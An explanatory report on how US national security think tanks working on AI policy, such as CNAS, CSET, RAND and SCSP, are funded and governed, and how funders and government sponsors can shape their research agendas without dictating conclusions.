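# Who funds national security think tanks that work on AI, and how independent they are

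## Security think tanks and the kinds of money they take

Think tanks produce policy research and advice for officials, the press and the public. Dozens of American think tanks work on national security, and many now employ specialists in artificial intelligence. These researchers write about how armed forces should use AI, how close Chinese laboratories are to American ones in AI, and what Washington should do with its chip export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools abroad. Some also work on existential risk, the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a permanent collapse.

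Security think tanks give away most of their work on AI, so they depend on funders such as federal agencies, defense contractors, technology companies, foreign governments and private foundations. Some of the foundations have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes risks from advanced AI. Most of these funders care what officials decide about AI, and some stand to gain or lose a great deal from those decisions. Critics therefore ask whether the money influences the think tanks' advice.

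### What think tanks do on AI

Think tanks mainly produce reports, but those with large AI programs do much more. For example, staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintain nearly 60 datasets on emerging technology, translate foreign documents on AI into English and fund outside technical research, according to CSET's *Who We Are*. They take their findings to officials through public events, a newsletter and testimony to Congress.

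People from think tanks testify before legislators and give officials similar advice in private briefings. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, testified at a House hearing on 8 March 2023 as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). He founded it in 2021 to recommend ways of keeping the United States competitive in AI, according to the biography that SCSP (2023) gave the House.

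Think tanks also train and connect people. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) announced, with two partner organizations, a part-time AI Policy Leadership Network for professionals from government, the military, think tanks and industry.

Staff also move between these think tanks and government. Before he founded SCSP, Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal body that advised on AI from 2018 to 2021. Of the 24 staff members whose careers SCSP describes, 15 worked for that commission. One of them, PJ Maykish, led classified research there, set up the portfolio on technology competition with China at the White House's National Security Council in 2021, and then joined SCSP. Others move from think tanks into government. Responsible Statecraft's critical article *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors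 at CNAS* (2021) reported at least 16 former CNAS affiliates in the Biden administration a month after it took office. CNAS managers encourage staff to advise presidential campaigns in their own time, and describe such work as "core to the Center's impact since its inception".

### How much officials rely on them

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) measures how often government bodies draw on think tanks' work. It covers every US document from January 1998 to 13 September 2021 in Overton, a database of documents written for or by policymakers. These documents, more than 1.8 million in total, came from 231 think tanks and 105 federal, state and city bodies.

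The researchers recorded whether each policy document cited by a government document came from a government body, an intergovernmental organization or a think tank. They called a cited document "science-based" if it cited at least one scientific publication. Of the 81,163 cited documents, 48,944 cited no science, and for these, government bodies mostly cited one another. Think tanks were the most common source of the 32,219 science-based documents, and produced close to 58% of those cited in Congress's own documents.

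When Democrats controlled the House, its committees were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks and less likely to cite right-leaning ones. Kim and colleagues classify the best-known security think tanks, including RAND, CNAS and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), as non-ideological.

The finding has limits that matter for AI. The comparison of three sources left out universities and companies. The data count Human Rights Watch, the Boston Consulting Group and even grantmakers such as the Hewlett Foundation as think tanks. The list of government bodies leaves out the Defense and State Departments, which are among the main readers of security research. CSET is missing from the think tanks, and SCSP opened three weeks after the data end. Nearly everything that now dominates the AI debate, including ChatGPT and the broad chip export controls of October 2022, also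 came after the data end.

A citation shows only that somebody used a document, and the decision may have gone the same way without it. Kim and colleagues note that influence also travels through private briefings, lobbying and personnel. Their study does not measure funding either. It uses each think tank's revenue, taken from Form 990 (the yearly tax return of US nonprofits), only as a control in some of the calculations, and its data do not record who pays whom. The study does establish that think tanks supply much of the research-backed policy writing that Congress uses, so anyone able to shape that writing would shape a good part of what legislators and their staff read.

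### Four legal forms

How much a payer could shape it depends first on who owns the organization and who governs it.

CNAS is an independent nonprofit with its own board, and no single funder owns it. It takes money from companies, foundations, governments and individuals, and names its donors once a year.

**University center.** CSET is part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, and the university's conflict-of-interest policy covers its staff, but CSET largely manages its own funding. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists its funders and gives the amounts in ranges. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, is the only funder in the top range of $10 million or more. Early on, CSET announced that a new agreement with its main funder would raise its total funding to more than $100 million over five years.

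A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run body with a long-term agreement to do research for a US agency. RAND, a nonprofit that grew out of a 1946 Army Air Forces project, operates four, one each for the Department of Homeland Security, the Army, the Air Force and the Office of the Secretary of War (called the Secretary of Defense until 2025). The centers are only part of RAND, and RAND's *How We're Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors.

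In its first years, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) described itself on its website as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Eric Schmidt both founded and chaired SCSP. *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) lists a bipartisan board that included Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who had also co-founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

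### How the money arrives

The same payer can send money in several ways, and each buys something different.

| Way the money arrives | What the payer gets | Who picks the question |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A study or service made to order | The payer, as a rule |
| Project grant | Work on a subject the payer wants covered | Both: the think tank proposes, the payer chooses what to fund |
| General support | A stronger organization, and no particular study | The think tank |
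| Corporate membership | Access to experts, briefings and events | The think tank, though members can request briefings |
| Event sponsorship | Visibility, such as a logo on the stage | The think tank, sometimes after talks with the sponsor |
| Paid travel | A researcher's attendance, and a chance to make a case in person | The host sets the program of the trip; no study need follow |
| Fellowship | A trained person, and ties between two institutions | The fellow and the host |

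Contracts give the payer the most control, sometimes including control over who may read the result. According to *The Fifth Estate* (Brookings, 2016), a book on American think tanks, government agencies largely set contract researchers' agendas, and the researchers can release many of their studies only with the agency's permission. Most of RAND's output is free to read, but RAND also does classified work.

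Grants give think tanks more freedom than client-funded work does. RAND's managers use gifts to study questions that are too big, complex or new for clients to pay for, including some about AI. Donors supported RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, for example. General support gives think tanks the most freedom. The Hewlett Foundation, a large funder of think tanks and a CSET donor, argues that this "core" money allows more intellectual independence and makes it harder to accuse a think tank of producing findings to suit a funder.

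Corporate membership fees are harder to classify. CNAS describes them as general operating support, and corporate partners get no report in return, but they do get time with the researchers. A company paying $35,000 a year may request two private briefings. At $65,000 it may request four and attend private roundtables on particular research projects, possibly while the researchers are still forming their views. From $125,000 it may request six, and may nominate an executive for the Board of Advisors if CNAS's leadership invites it to. CNAS also tells prospective partners that they will "shape strategic policy conversations". Event sponsors usually want less. Open Think Tank Network's *How to fundraise*, a guide for new think tanks, recommends caution about how involved a sponsor intends to be, and notes that sponsors pay for events more often than for publications because of the possible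 conflict of interest.

Some fellowships use a donor's money to place people in government, and others send government staff to think tanks. *Working the Refs*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of Schmidt, says that a Federation of American Scientists program with Schmidt as a primary benefactor had placed at least 24 fellows in influential government posts. The Pentagon has long let some senior officers spend a year at a university or think tank instead of a war college. The U.S. Navy says it wants "cadres of naval strategists and innovative thinkers" from such programs. The host gets a colleague with recent military experience who may well be promoted, since the fellowship is a pipeline to the upper ranks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon's break with Ivy League leaves colleges bracing for further changes* (2026).

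An agency can also withdraw the fellows it lends. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled 93 of these fellowships at 22 institutions, starting with the 2026–27 academic year, in the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026). Fifteen were at Washington think tanks: four at CSIS, two each at CNAS, Brookings, the Atlantic Council, the Council on Foreign Relations and New America, and one at the Stimson Center. Hegseth attached a list of 21 possible replacements, all universities or government centers. One criterion for inclusion was "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell* (Parnell, 2026) defended the cuts with complaints about universities and did not mention think tanks. Carrie Lee, who used to teach in the military's senior education system,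 told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that the department was cutting itself off from a major source of research just as it was increasing its focus on AI.

### Two senses of independence

Think tanks and their critics often mean different things by "independence." Independence of conclusions means the funder has no say in what a study finds or recommends, while independence of agenda means the funder has no say in which questions are studied or who studies them.

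A think tank can reach its findings independently without choosing its own questions. In its answers to common questions, RAND describes its topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests" and its research as "guided solely by evidence and data". If an Army office asks which AI system would best speed up targeting, RAND's analysts may answer honestly, but nobody has paid them to ask whether faster targeting is a good idea. RAND's *Research Integrity* describes safeguards such as conflict-of-interest screening, open publication and naming the funder of each published study, which protect the findings but do little about who chooses the questions.

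CNAS also combines editorial control with respect for donors' wishes. Under its policy, each contribution comes with an acceptance letter stating that CNAS keeps full control over any content the money pays for, and CNAS commits to using donors' funds "in accordance with their wishes". A company that wants more work on chip export controls can therefore give money for that purpose, but it has no right to change what CNAS writes. CSET has stronger formal independence, because it draws its agenda from policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas, with no role for donors. Even so, CSET exists on its current scale because a funder decided that Washington needed a center for AI and national security. The question of whether the agenda is independent of the funder hardly arises at SCSP, because its founder is also its chair.

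Think tanks can be independent in what they conclude and in what they choose to study, and much of the dispute over their funding comes from answering a charge about one with evidence about the other. In 2021, Responsible Statecraft asked whether CNAS was publishing reports that directly promoted its donors' interests. CNAS's policy on editorial control is a good reply if the charge is that donors dictate findings, but a poor one if the charge is that donors' interests decide what CNAS studies, because a center can control its own text and still publish mostly what its donors want. The Quincy Institute publishes Responsible Statecraft and runs the Think Tank Funding Tracker, a public database of donors. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* raises wider concerns, including self-censorship and the filtering of perspectives, which can happen without donors editing drafts.

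Funders may not need to influence a think tank's agenda. Transparify's *Think Tank Funding* (2014) points out that they can choose to support think tanks whose views are already close to their own.

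## How funding can shape research without dictating it

Funders rarely have to tell researchers what to conclude. They can decide which topics get funded and who gets hired, comment on drafts, and decline to renew a grant. Researchers know this, and some adjust their work before anyone asks. The donor lists that think tanks publish don't show any of this influence, so the evidence comes mostly from internal documents and interviews.

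Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who study nuclear policy at Sciences Po in Paris, conducted such interviews for *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They examined the world's 45 top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and national security, including Brookings, CSIS, the Atlantic Council and some Chinese institutes. They checked each one for donations from companies that make nuclear weapons and from governments whose security strategies rely on nuclear deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation.

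The study reports that 58% of the 45 think tanks took money from companies with a stake in nuclear weapons, 91% from governments with such a stake and 56% from both. By these figures, about 93% of the sample (58 + 91 − 56), or 42 think tanks, took money from at least one of the two. But *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, an essay by Egeland and Pelopidas on the study, says that all 45 acknowledged such funding, and the percentages don't account for the other three. On either count, nearly every leading think tank in the field takes money from a funder with a stake in nuclear weapons. Funders who want to abolish the weapons give very little by comparison.

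These figures cannot show whether the money changed anything. Most think tanks do not publish exact amounts, so Egeland and Pelopidas could not distinguish a think tank that gets 1% of its budget from a missile maker from one that gets half. They expect the size and duration of donations to matter. A fair test would also compare think tanks that take such money with similar ones that refuse it, but the sample contained few, if any, that refuse it.

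The interviews therefore carry most of the argument. Egeland and Pelopidas spoke to current and former think tank staff and to grant managers, who hand out money for companies and governments. They promised everyone anonymity, which probably made people franker but prevents outsiders from checking what they said. From these conversations Egeland and Pelopidas identified three channels of influence:

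- Censorship, in which a funder, or a think tank director acting for one, suppresses a finding or a voice.
- Self-censorship, in which researchers avoid questions or findings that they expect a funder to dislike.
- Perspective filtering, in which funders decide which views get the money to be heard, without changing anyone's mind.

They found that censorship was rare and self-censorship common, and they judged perspective filtering the most important.

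### Topics and people

Funders begin filtering research when they choose its subject. One interviewee told Egeland and Pelopidas, "If you can control which questions are asked, you also control the discourse." Some funders also want to know the conclusions in advance. When Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center was raising money for research on armed drones, a potential backer asked whether she was going to say that drones were bad, and added that it would not fund work that did. Stohl described the exchange in a New York Times investigation of think tanks and their corporate donors, which the Boston public broadcaster WGBH (2016) also published. A backer like this can refuse a grant before there is any report to censor.

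Companies can also pay for sound research that draws attention away from their products. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites Coca-Cola, which funded extensive research on the link between obesity and a lack of exercise. The paper argues that Google, Facebook and Twitter did something similar when they funded or assisted studies of ways to discourage users from sharing undesirable posts, because this work put the blame on users and not on the design of the platforms. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) also found that research with industry ties leaned toward certain topics. A company that dislikes chip export controls could likewise fund honest work on training more American engineers without asking anyone to write against the controls.

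Funders also affect who gets to work as an analyst. Bryan McGrath, a former naval officer, offered to write a study for Huntington Ingalls, the only builder of American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, as a private consultant. The company turned him down. He asked again after joining the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and Huntington paid $100,000 toward a report that strengthened its case for more carriers. McGrath told the Times that "a think tank has more prestige."

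McGrath had always favored carriers, and he denied that the company had bought his opinion. He was probably right. This was a selection effect, in which a funder chooses a researcher who already agrees with it. But Hudson paid McGrath only if he raised money for his own research, so a naval expert who thought carriers were obsolete would have needed a different donor to get paid there.

Pelopidas made the same point about sincerity in *Think Tank Funding in America*, a 2025 Quincy Institute panel discussion. He said that think tanks respond to questions about funding by saying that their analysts believe what they write. He accepts this, but argues that the money has still had an effect if funders' expectations lead a think tank to hire people who already agree with the funders. Brett Heinz, who co-wrote a report on CNAS's ties to the defense industry, calls the result an "artificial consensus".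 Experts can also agree because the evidence supports one view, so agreement alone does not prove that anyone selected them for their opinions.

### From self-censorship to lost grants

Most of the analysts whom Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed admitted to censoring themselves, and all of them considered this a serious problem for the field. Several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. A grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems hoped that funding would make recipients think twice before saying anything that might harm the company. The manager had little interest in the research itself: "If I wanted substantial, solid analysis, I would go elsewhere." Pelopidas told the Quincy panel that the same manager had recommended funding potential critics as a way to avoid a debate.

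Self-censorship is hard to study because a report that an analyst decided not to write leaves little evidence. Analysts may also misjudge what a funder would tolerate and avoid subjects the funder would have supported.

Some funders can comment on drafts. Huntington Ingalls received regular briefings on McGrath's research and could suggest changes to early drafts, though McGrath said he had not accepted all of them. The Times reviewed documents from more than a dozen think tanks and found that some of these organizations had discussed a report's likely conclusions with donors before finishing the research. It also found that donors' comments on drafts had helped shape the final versions. Brookings, the investigation's main subject, replied that the reporters had "cherry picked phrases" and misrepresented its work, according to Fortune (2016).

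Showing a draft to a donor can help catch mistakes, since a company may know its own technology better than the analyst does. But unless the think tank publishes what it changed, readers cannot tell whether the donor's comments led it to correct a fact or soften a judgment.

Some funders have reportedly censored research directly. One analyst told Egeland and Pelopidas that a major funder had intervened and ended an entire project. At another think tank, pressure from a funder steered a report away from criticism, and analysts were told to write about terrorists instead of "government militarism", according to Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023).

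A displeased funder can also stop paying. One interviewee had worked at a think tank that went bankrupt after a government abruptly withdrew its money. That government relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and the think tank had published a lot of criticism of nuclear deterrence. The interviewee was certain that the motive was political, but Egeland and Pelopidas had no evidence beyond his account. Even rare cases like this can affect behavior. A grant manager said that recipients know they "might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal", and analysts who have seen a critical institute close can draw the same conclusion.

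In their study, Egeland and Pelopidas urge scholars and journalists to treat think tanks that accept large donations from vested interests as public relations operations. Their essay is milder. In it they say that they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks, and worry mainly about the makeup of the field as a whole. Their evidence fits the essay better. Anonymous interviews can establish that funders sometimes interfere and that analysts often hold back, but not that every think tank with a large donor does public relations.

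### One hundred analysts

Perspective filtering can change a debate even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose that 100 analysts each write one report on chip export controls, and 50 of them favor tighter controls. A funder who also favors tighter controls then pays for 40 more reports by analysts from that half. Now 90 of the 140 reports, or 64%, favor tighter controls, up from 50%. The new reports may be as careful as the first 100. But an official who read all the reports could easily conclude that nearly two-thirds of the experts want tighter controls, when the analysts are still evenly split.

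In real research communities the effect can also grow over time. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) traces how this happened in heart medicine. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and the research team around Harvard judged them by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Others, such as Joel Morganroth, judged them by whether they made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks.

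Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick test. When one of them found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Morganroth, another researcher they hired, used the same methods before and after they hired him. Those who stayed with the quick test published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the default even among cardiologists without industry money. In 1989 a randomized trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

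Holman and Bruner wanted to rule out the possibility that money had swayed the researchers unconsciously, so they built a computer model in which it could not. Each of 20 simulated researchers repeatedly tests whichever of two treatments currently looks better, shares the results with colleagues, and updates their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. One treatment works 50% of the time and the other 45%, but the researchers use different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better than it is.

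In one simulation, a company that sells the worse of two treatments funds every researcher whose method overstates how well that treatment works by more than a set margin. The money pays only for extra trials. Occasionally a newcomer replaces a researcher and copies the method of someone in the group, most likely one of the more productive members. None of the researchers consider the company's wishes, yet even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding lowered the likelihood further. The company could not bias the group when all the researchers used the same method, because then it had nobody to favor.

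In the model, selection alone can mislead an honest community, but the model does not measure how strong this effect is among Washington's think tanks. Officials have other sources of advice, which should weaken the effect. However, nobody can run a randomized trial of chip export controls, so a lopsided collection of reports might go uncorrected for longer than the heart research did.

A funder may be able to influence policy without paying for new research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a propagandist who shows policymakers only the genuine findings that suit an industry. In several respects this worked better than producing biased studies, particularly when the research community was large and the question was difficult, because such a community produces many results that are misleading out of context. In the example of the 100 analysts, the funder could pay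 for events and private briefings where officials meet only the 50 supporters, without commissioning any more reports.

### What a promise of no influence covers

Think tanks commonly answer questions about their funding by promising that donors have no influence over findings. In the example, each of the 40 extra reports could truthfully include that promise, since the funder need not have seen any drafts. Such a promise, if honest, rules out censorship and forced edits, but the funder still shifted the debate just by choosing the authors.

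For example, JPMorgan Chase gave Brookings $15 million for a project to help American cities grow through international trade. In the contract documents, Brookings kept control of its reports' conclusions and promised not to help the bank win business. The Times did not report that JPMorgan had changed any finding. But internal papers show that both sides knew how well the subject suited the bank, which lends to companies in those cities. One Brookings fellow wrote that the project had to be a "marriage" between the bank's corporate interests and Brookings's intellectual leadership. Executives on both sides said they had agreed on a worthy agenda. That may be true, but perspective filtering would also look like agreement to the people involved.

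General support, which a think tank may spend as it chooses, seems the obvious remedy. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, a consultancy that studies the sector, told the Quincy Institute panel that how a think tank receives money affects its autonomy more than who gives it. She argued that a think tank that relies on short projects has little time to develop its own ideas, even if it has many donors. Pelopidas, on the same panel, thought the most important question was whether the funder had a conflict of interest.

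Even general support does little to reduce perspective filtering, because the donor still chooses which think tanks to fund. If the funder in the example gave unrestricted money only to the think tanks that employed the 50 supporters, those think tanks would probably hire more staff and publish more, and the share of reports favoring tighter controls would rise much as before.

### Neglected questions and rival funders

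Outside funders also pay for research on questions that governments and companies would rather ignore, and a field can narrow when those funders leave. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations withdrew from nuclear security in the 1990s because they saw few chances to change policy, and the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations have since left work on nuclear risk for similar reasons, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution. Their departures may help explain why Egeland and Pelopidas found so little money from opponents of nuclear weapons. Egeland and Pelopidas's own study also depended on an outside funder, the European Research Council. Pelopidas's program refuses money from weapons makers and disarmament advocates. Pelopidas says nobody in nuclear policy analysis had asked about the effects of funding before.

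Funders who disagree can also offset one another. If a second funder paid opponents of tighter chip controls for 40 reports, supporters would again have written half of the reports, 90 of 180. This works only if the two sides have similar amounts to spend, which was far from true in nuclear policy. The balance may be better in AI policy, where some funders sell chips and others fear what those chips will make possible.

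Having many donors is also safer for an individual think tank. In an On Think Tanks survey with valid responses from 297 think tanks in 95 countries, most got no more than 30% of their money from any single donor, but a fifth got 80% or more from one. A think tank with ten donors can risk offending one of them. If all ten are defense contractors, though, it may have no more freedom to question military spending than if one contractor were its only donor.

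Adding a neutral funder can make things worse. Holman and Bruner added a public science agency to their model. When the agency funded the most productive researchers, it mostly rewarded those whom the company had already made productive, and the group became less likely to find the better treatment. The same could happen to the 100 analysts. If a foundation with no opinion on chip controls paid the most prolific analysts for 20 more reports after the first funder's 40, the money would go to supporters, and their share of the reports would rise from 64% to 69%.

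In the model, the agency did help when it ignored company-funded trials in judging each researcher's productivity. A foundation could follow the same rule and ignore reports that interested parties paid for, but it would have to know who paid for each one. Hudson, for example, launched McGrath's carrier report in a House office building without mentioning Huntington Ingalls's money, and added the disclosure months later, after the Times asked about it.

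## Federal contracts and federally funded research centers

RAND receives nearly all the federal money that goes to leading American think tanks. The Quincy Institute counted at least $1.49 billion in federal payments to 50 prominent think tanks since 2019, and RAND received about $1.4 billion of it. The other 49 shared roughly $90 million.

RAND gets so much federal money because, unlike most think tanks, it runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which agencies use to fill long-term gaps in their own expertise. An FFRDC gets steady funding and access to information that other researchers don't normally see. In return, it gives up much of its freedom to choose its work and customers.

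### How an FFRDC works

An agency creates a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) by signing a sponsoring agreement with the university, nonprofit or company that will run it. The Pentagon sponsors ten of these centers and committed about $2.6 billion to them in fiscal year 2021, according to *Federal Research Centers* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

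Each of the ten has a primary sponsor, a military or Pentagon office that oversees its work. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, limits each agreement to five years. Before renewing, it requires the sponsor to review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has stayed objective and independent. If the center passes, the Pentagon has historically awarded the next contract without competition. Some companies have objected that they could provide similar support, but the relationships tend to last. The Navy's center dates from 1942, and RAND's Air Force center from 1948.

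FFRDC staff can see data that ordinary contractors can't, including companies' confidential information, and they can work with government employees and equipment. If the Air Force wanted to know which of two firms had built the better AI pilot for its drones, a center could examine both firms' data. A center that also sold software could exploit what it learned, so the Pentagon forbids its FFRDCs to do commercial work or to bid for most other federal contracts. The Department of Defense instruction that sets these limits for all ten centers, *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), also restricts their parent organizations. A nonprofit such as RAND may work for governments and other nonprofits outside its centers, but normally not for for-profit companies.

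An office that wants a study writes a project description covering the research design, method, schedule and expected product. It may talk to the center's staff while drafting, so the researchers can influence the question. The primary sponsor must approve every project, including work for other agencies, before it goes on contract. At least once a year, the sponsor and the main clients meet the center to discuss its performance and program plan, and the sponsor issues guidance for the year ahead.

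Congress limits how many staff years (about 1,810 hours of paid technical work each) the Pentagon may buy from its FFRDCs. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* puts the ceiling at 6,053 staff years, including 1,148 for centers that do studies and analysis, and notes that sponsors ask for far more than the ceiling allows. AI projects therefore compete with projects on ships, pay and ammunition, and the sponsor decides which to drop. A center may also do some independent research to prepare for future needs, but the sponsor monitors that research.

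An agency can fund a year's research agenda with a single order. In October 2024 the Air Force placed a one-year, $31.7 million order for the "RAND FY25 Core Plan" without competition, according to the contract database HigherGov.

The Pentagon requires each center's sponsoring agreement to describe how reviewers will check work before release, but it does not set a single procedure, so the process can vary by center. Centers must also send their results to the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's research library, unless the documents are Top Secret or belong to a few other protected categories. Other officials can then get the work, but the public may not be able to, because the library also holds restricted documents.

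### The main centers and their AI work

RAND's clients in fiscal year 2025 included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds experimental technology. RAND lists clients whose active projects totaled at least $100,000 but does not give the subject of each project.

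The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) runs two centers, one that does studies for the Pentagon's acquisition office and one that does research on communications and computing for the National Security Agency. Much of the second center's work is likely to stay secret because of its client. The CNA Corporation runs the Center for Naval Analyses for the Navy, and its analysts have written publicly about Russia's military use of AI.

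MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, which helps the Pentagon design and test complex systems, is closer to an engineering firm than to a think tank. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of ways to attack AI systems. Two university centers, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, develop technology for the Pentagon. These bodies can affect AI policy without writing about it, because officials rely on their tests and technical advice when deciding what to buy.

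### RAND's revenue in fiscal year 2025

RAND reported revenue of $469.7 million for the year that ended on 30 September 2025.

| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | 82.1 | 17% |
| Health and Human Services | 72.6 | 15% |
| Homeland Security | 58.3 | 12% |
| Air Force | 55.7 | 12% |
| Army | 47.1 | 10% |
| Other federal agencies | 18.4 | 4% |
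| **All federal agencies** | **334.2** | **71%** |
| Contributions and foundations | 91.4 | 19% |
| State and local governments, foreign governments, universities and others | 41.2 | 9% |
| Private sector | 2.9 | Under 1% |

RAND depends heavily on the federal government, but less on the military than its reputation suggests. The Army, the Air Force, the defense secretary's office and other national security agencies supplied $184.9 million, or 39% of the total. The health department paid more than either the Army or the Air Force.

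The private share is tiny partly because FFRDC rules normally keep RAND from working for companies. The rules do allow work for nonprofits, so foundations can pay for research that a chip company normally could not commission. Some of RAND's largest gifts for AI research come from philanthropies linked to effective altruism.

RAND calculates the $469.7 million "net of subcontracts and RAND-initiated research". The figures therefore show who paid for the research that RAND's staff did for others. They exclude money that clients paid RAND but that RAND passed on to other organizations for part of the work, so they understate how much money agencies sent through RAND. They also exclude research that RAND chose to do on its own initiative, and the amount of that research would be a good measure of how far RAND controls its own agenda.

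The amount left out is probably modest. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* list $426.2 million in contracts and grants for fiscal year 2025, versus $410.5 million for the comparable lines in the table. The difference of about $16 million is only a rough guide, since the two documents may classify some payments differently. RAND's audited total is much larger, at $555.7 million, but it includes about $30 million in investment returns and a higher figure for contributions, which the accounts record when a donor makes a firm promise, even if the money arrives later.

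### How a government client can bend research

Government agencies often pay for research on their own programs, so they have an interest in what it finds. The bans on commercial work limit the ties between companies and a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), but they also leave the center with fewer customers other than the government.

An agency can skew research by choosing the question, and the approval rules can keep other offices from commissioning a study of a different one. If one Pentagon office commissioned a study of how to introduce an AI system quickly, and another wanted to know whether the system was worth buying, the primary sponsor would have to approve the second study and fit it under the ceiling on staff years.

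Secrecy gives agencies more control over unwelcome findings. Congressional staff without the right clearance and access cannot read a classified study, and outside analysts cannot check it. Some secrecy is necessary, because a report on how to fool an American targeting system would help an enemy do it. But officials can also restrict a report because it embarrasses them, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason applies.

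On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's weapons testing office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Officials argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into profiles of American weaknesses. Earlier that year, defense officials blocked the release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter, for the first time in more than 20 years. Neither case involved an FFRDC, but a research center under a Pentagon contract has much less power to resist such restrictions than GAO, which answers to Congress.

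A center may also worry about its next contract. The sponsor grades it every year on at least four things: technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness. Independence is not one of those four, though the five-year review does consider it. A center that kept answering questions the client hadn't asked could lose marks for responsiveness. Other officials might not notice the lower grade, because GAO found that the Pentagon's central research office was not guaranteed to see the yearly grades. Some sponsors had also resisted giving that office details of project spending. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation that sponsors report on performance every year.

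Sponsors' reviews and discarded project ideas are seldom public, so it is hard to know how often agencies skew research in these ways. The FFRDC rules show only that sponsors have the means to do so.

### What protects the researchers

Stable funding is the main protection for the independence of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An analyst at an ordinary think tank who offends a client may have no work the next month, but an FFRDC has an agreement lasting up to five years, and its sponsor must keep support reasonably steady. Federal purchasing rules encourage long relationships partly to help centers stay objective. A sponsor that wants to end the relationship must tell the other agencies that use the center and let them take over sponsorship. It would also lose analysts who may have spent decades learning its problems.

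Having several clients also helps a think tank stay independent. RAND's largest source of federal funding supplies only 17% of its revenue, so RAND could survive a dispute with any one client.

Peer reviewers who did not work on a study can catch a weak method or a conclusion that the data don't support. But peer review, like RAND's other integrity rules, does not help when no client asks a question or when the client can lawfully keep the answer secret.

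The agencies in the table all answer to the president, so an administration that distrusted RAND could threaten 71% of its revenue at once. In normal times this risk is smaller, because the agencies have separate budgets and interests, and one would not care much if RAND annoyed another.

### Pressure since 2025

In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began cutting the Pentagon's ties with outside experts and shrinking some of its own sources of independent analysis.

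The Office of Net Assessment, an internal Pentagon think tank founded in 1973, compared American military strength with that of rivals. It often looked 20 to 30 years ahead and hired outside contractors to help. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered managers to reassign its staff and cancel related contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities" (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). A CNAS commentary (2025) urged the Pentagon to reconsider, describing the office as a source of independent advice to the defense secretary. Think tanks had a more practical reason to miss the office, because few clients pay for research on problems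 that may be decades away.

The office's present status is unclear. In June 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) placed Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in its historical list of key officials. But *Office of Net Assessment* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a weak source that reproduces a Wikipedia article, describes the closure as temporary and the office as restored with a smaller budget. Both could be right if the work resumed without the old director's post. RAND's client list, updated in October 2026, still names the office, but this doesn't settle the matter because the list covers projects active in a fiscal year that began more than five months before Hegseth's order.

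In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a prominent annual conference, shortly before it started. Parnell said the forum's values "do not align with the values of the DoD", according to Breaking Defense (2025). Days later the department announced that its public affairs office would vet every event to which outsiders invited defense officials (Bertuca 2025, *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events*). Meanwhile it suspended participation in all think tank events until further notice, according to Fox News.

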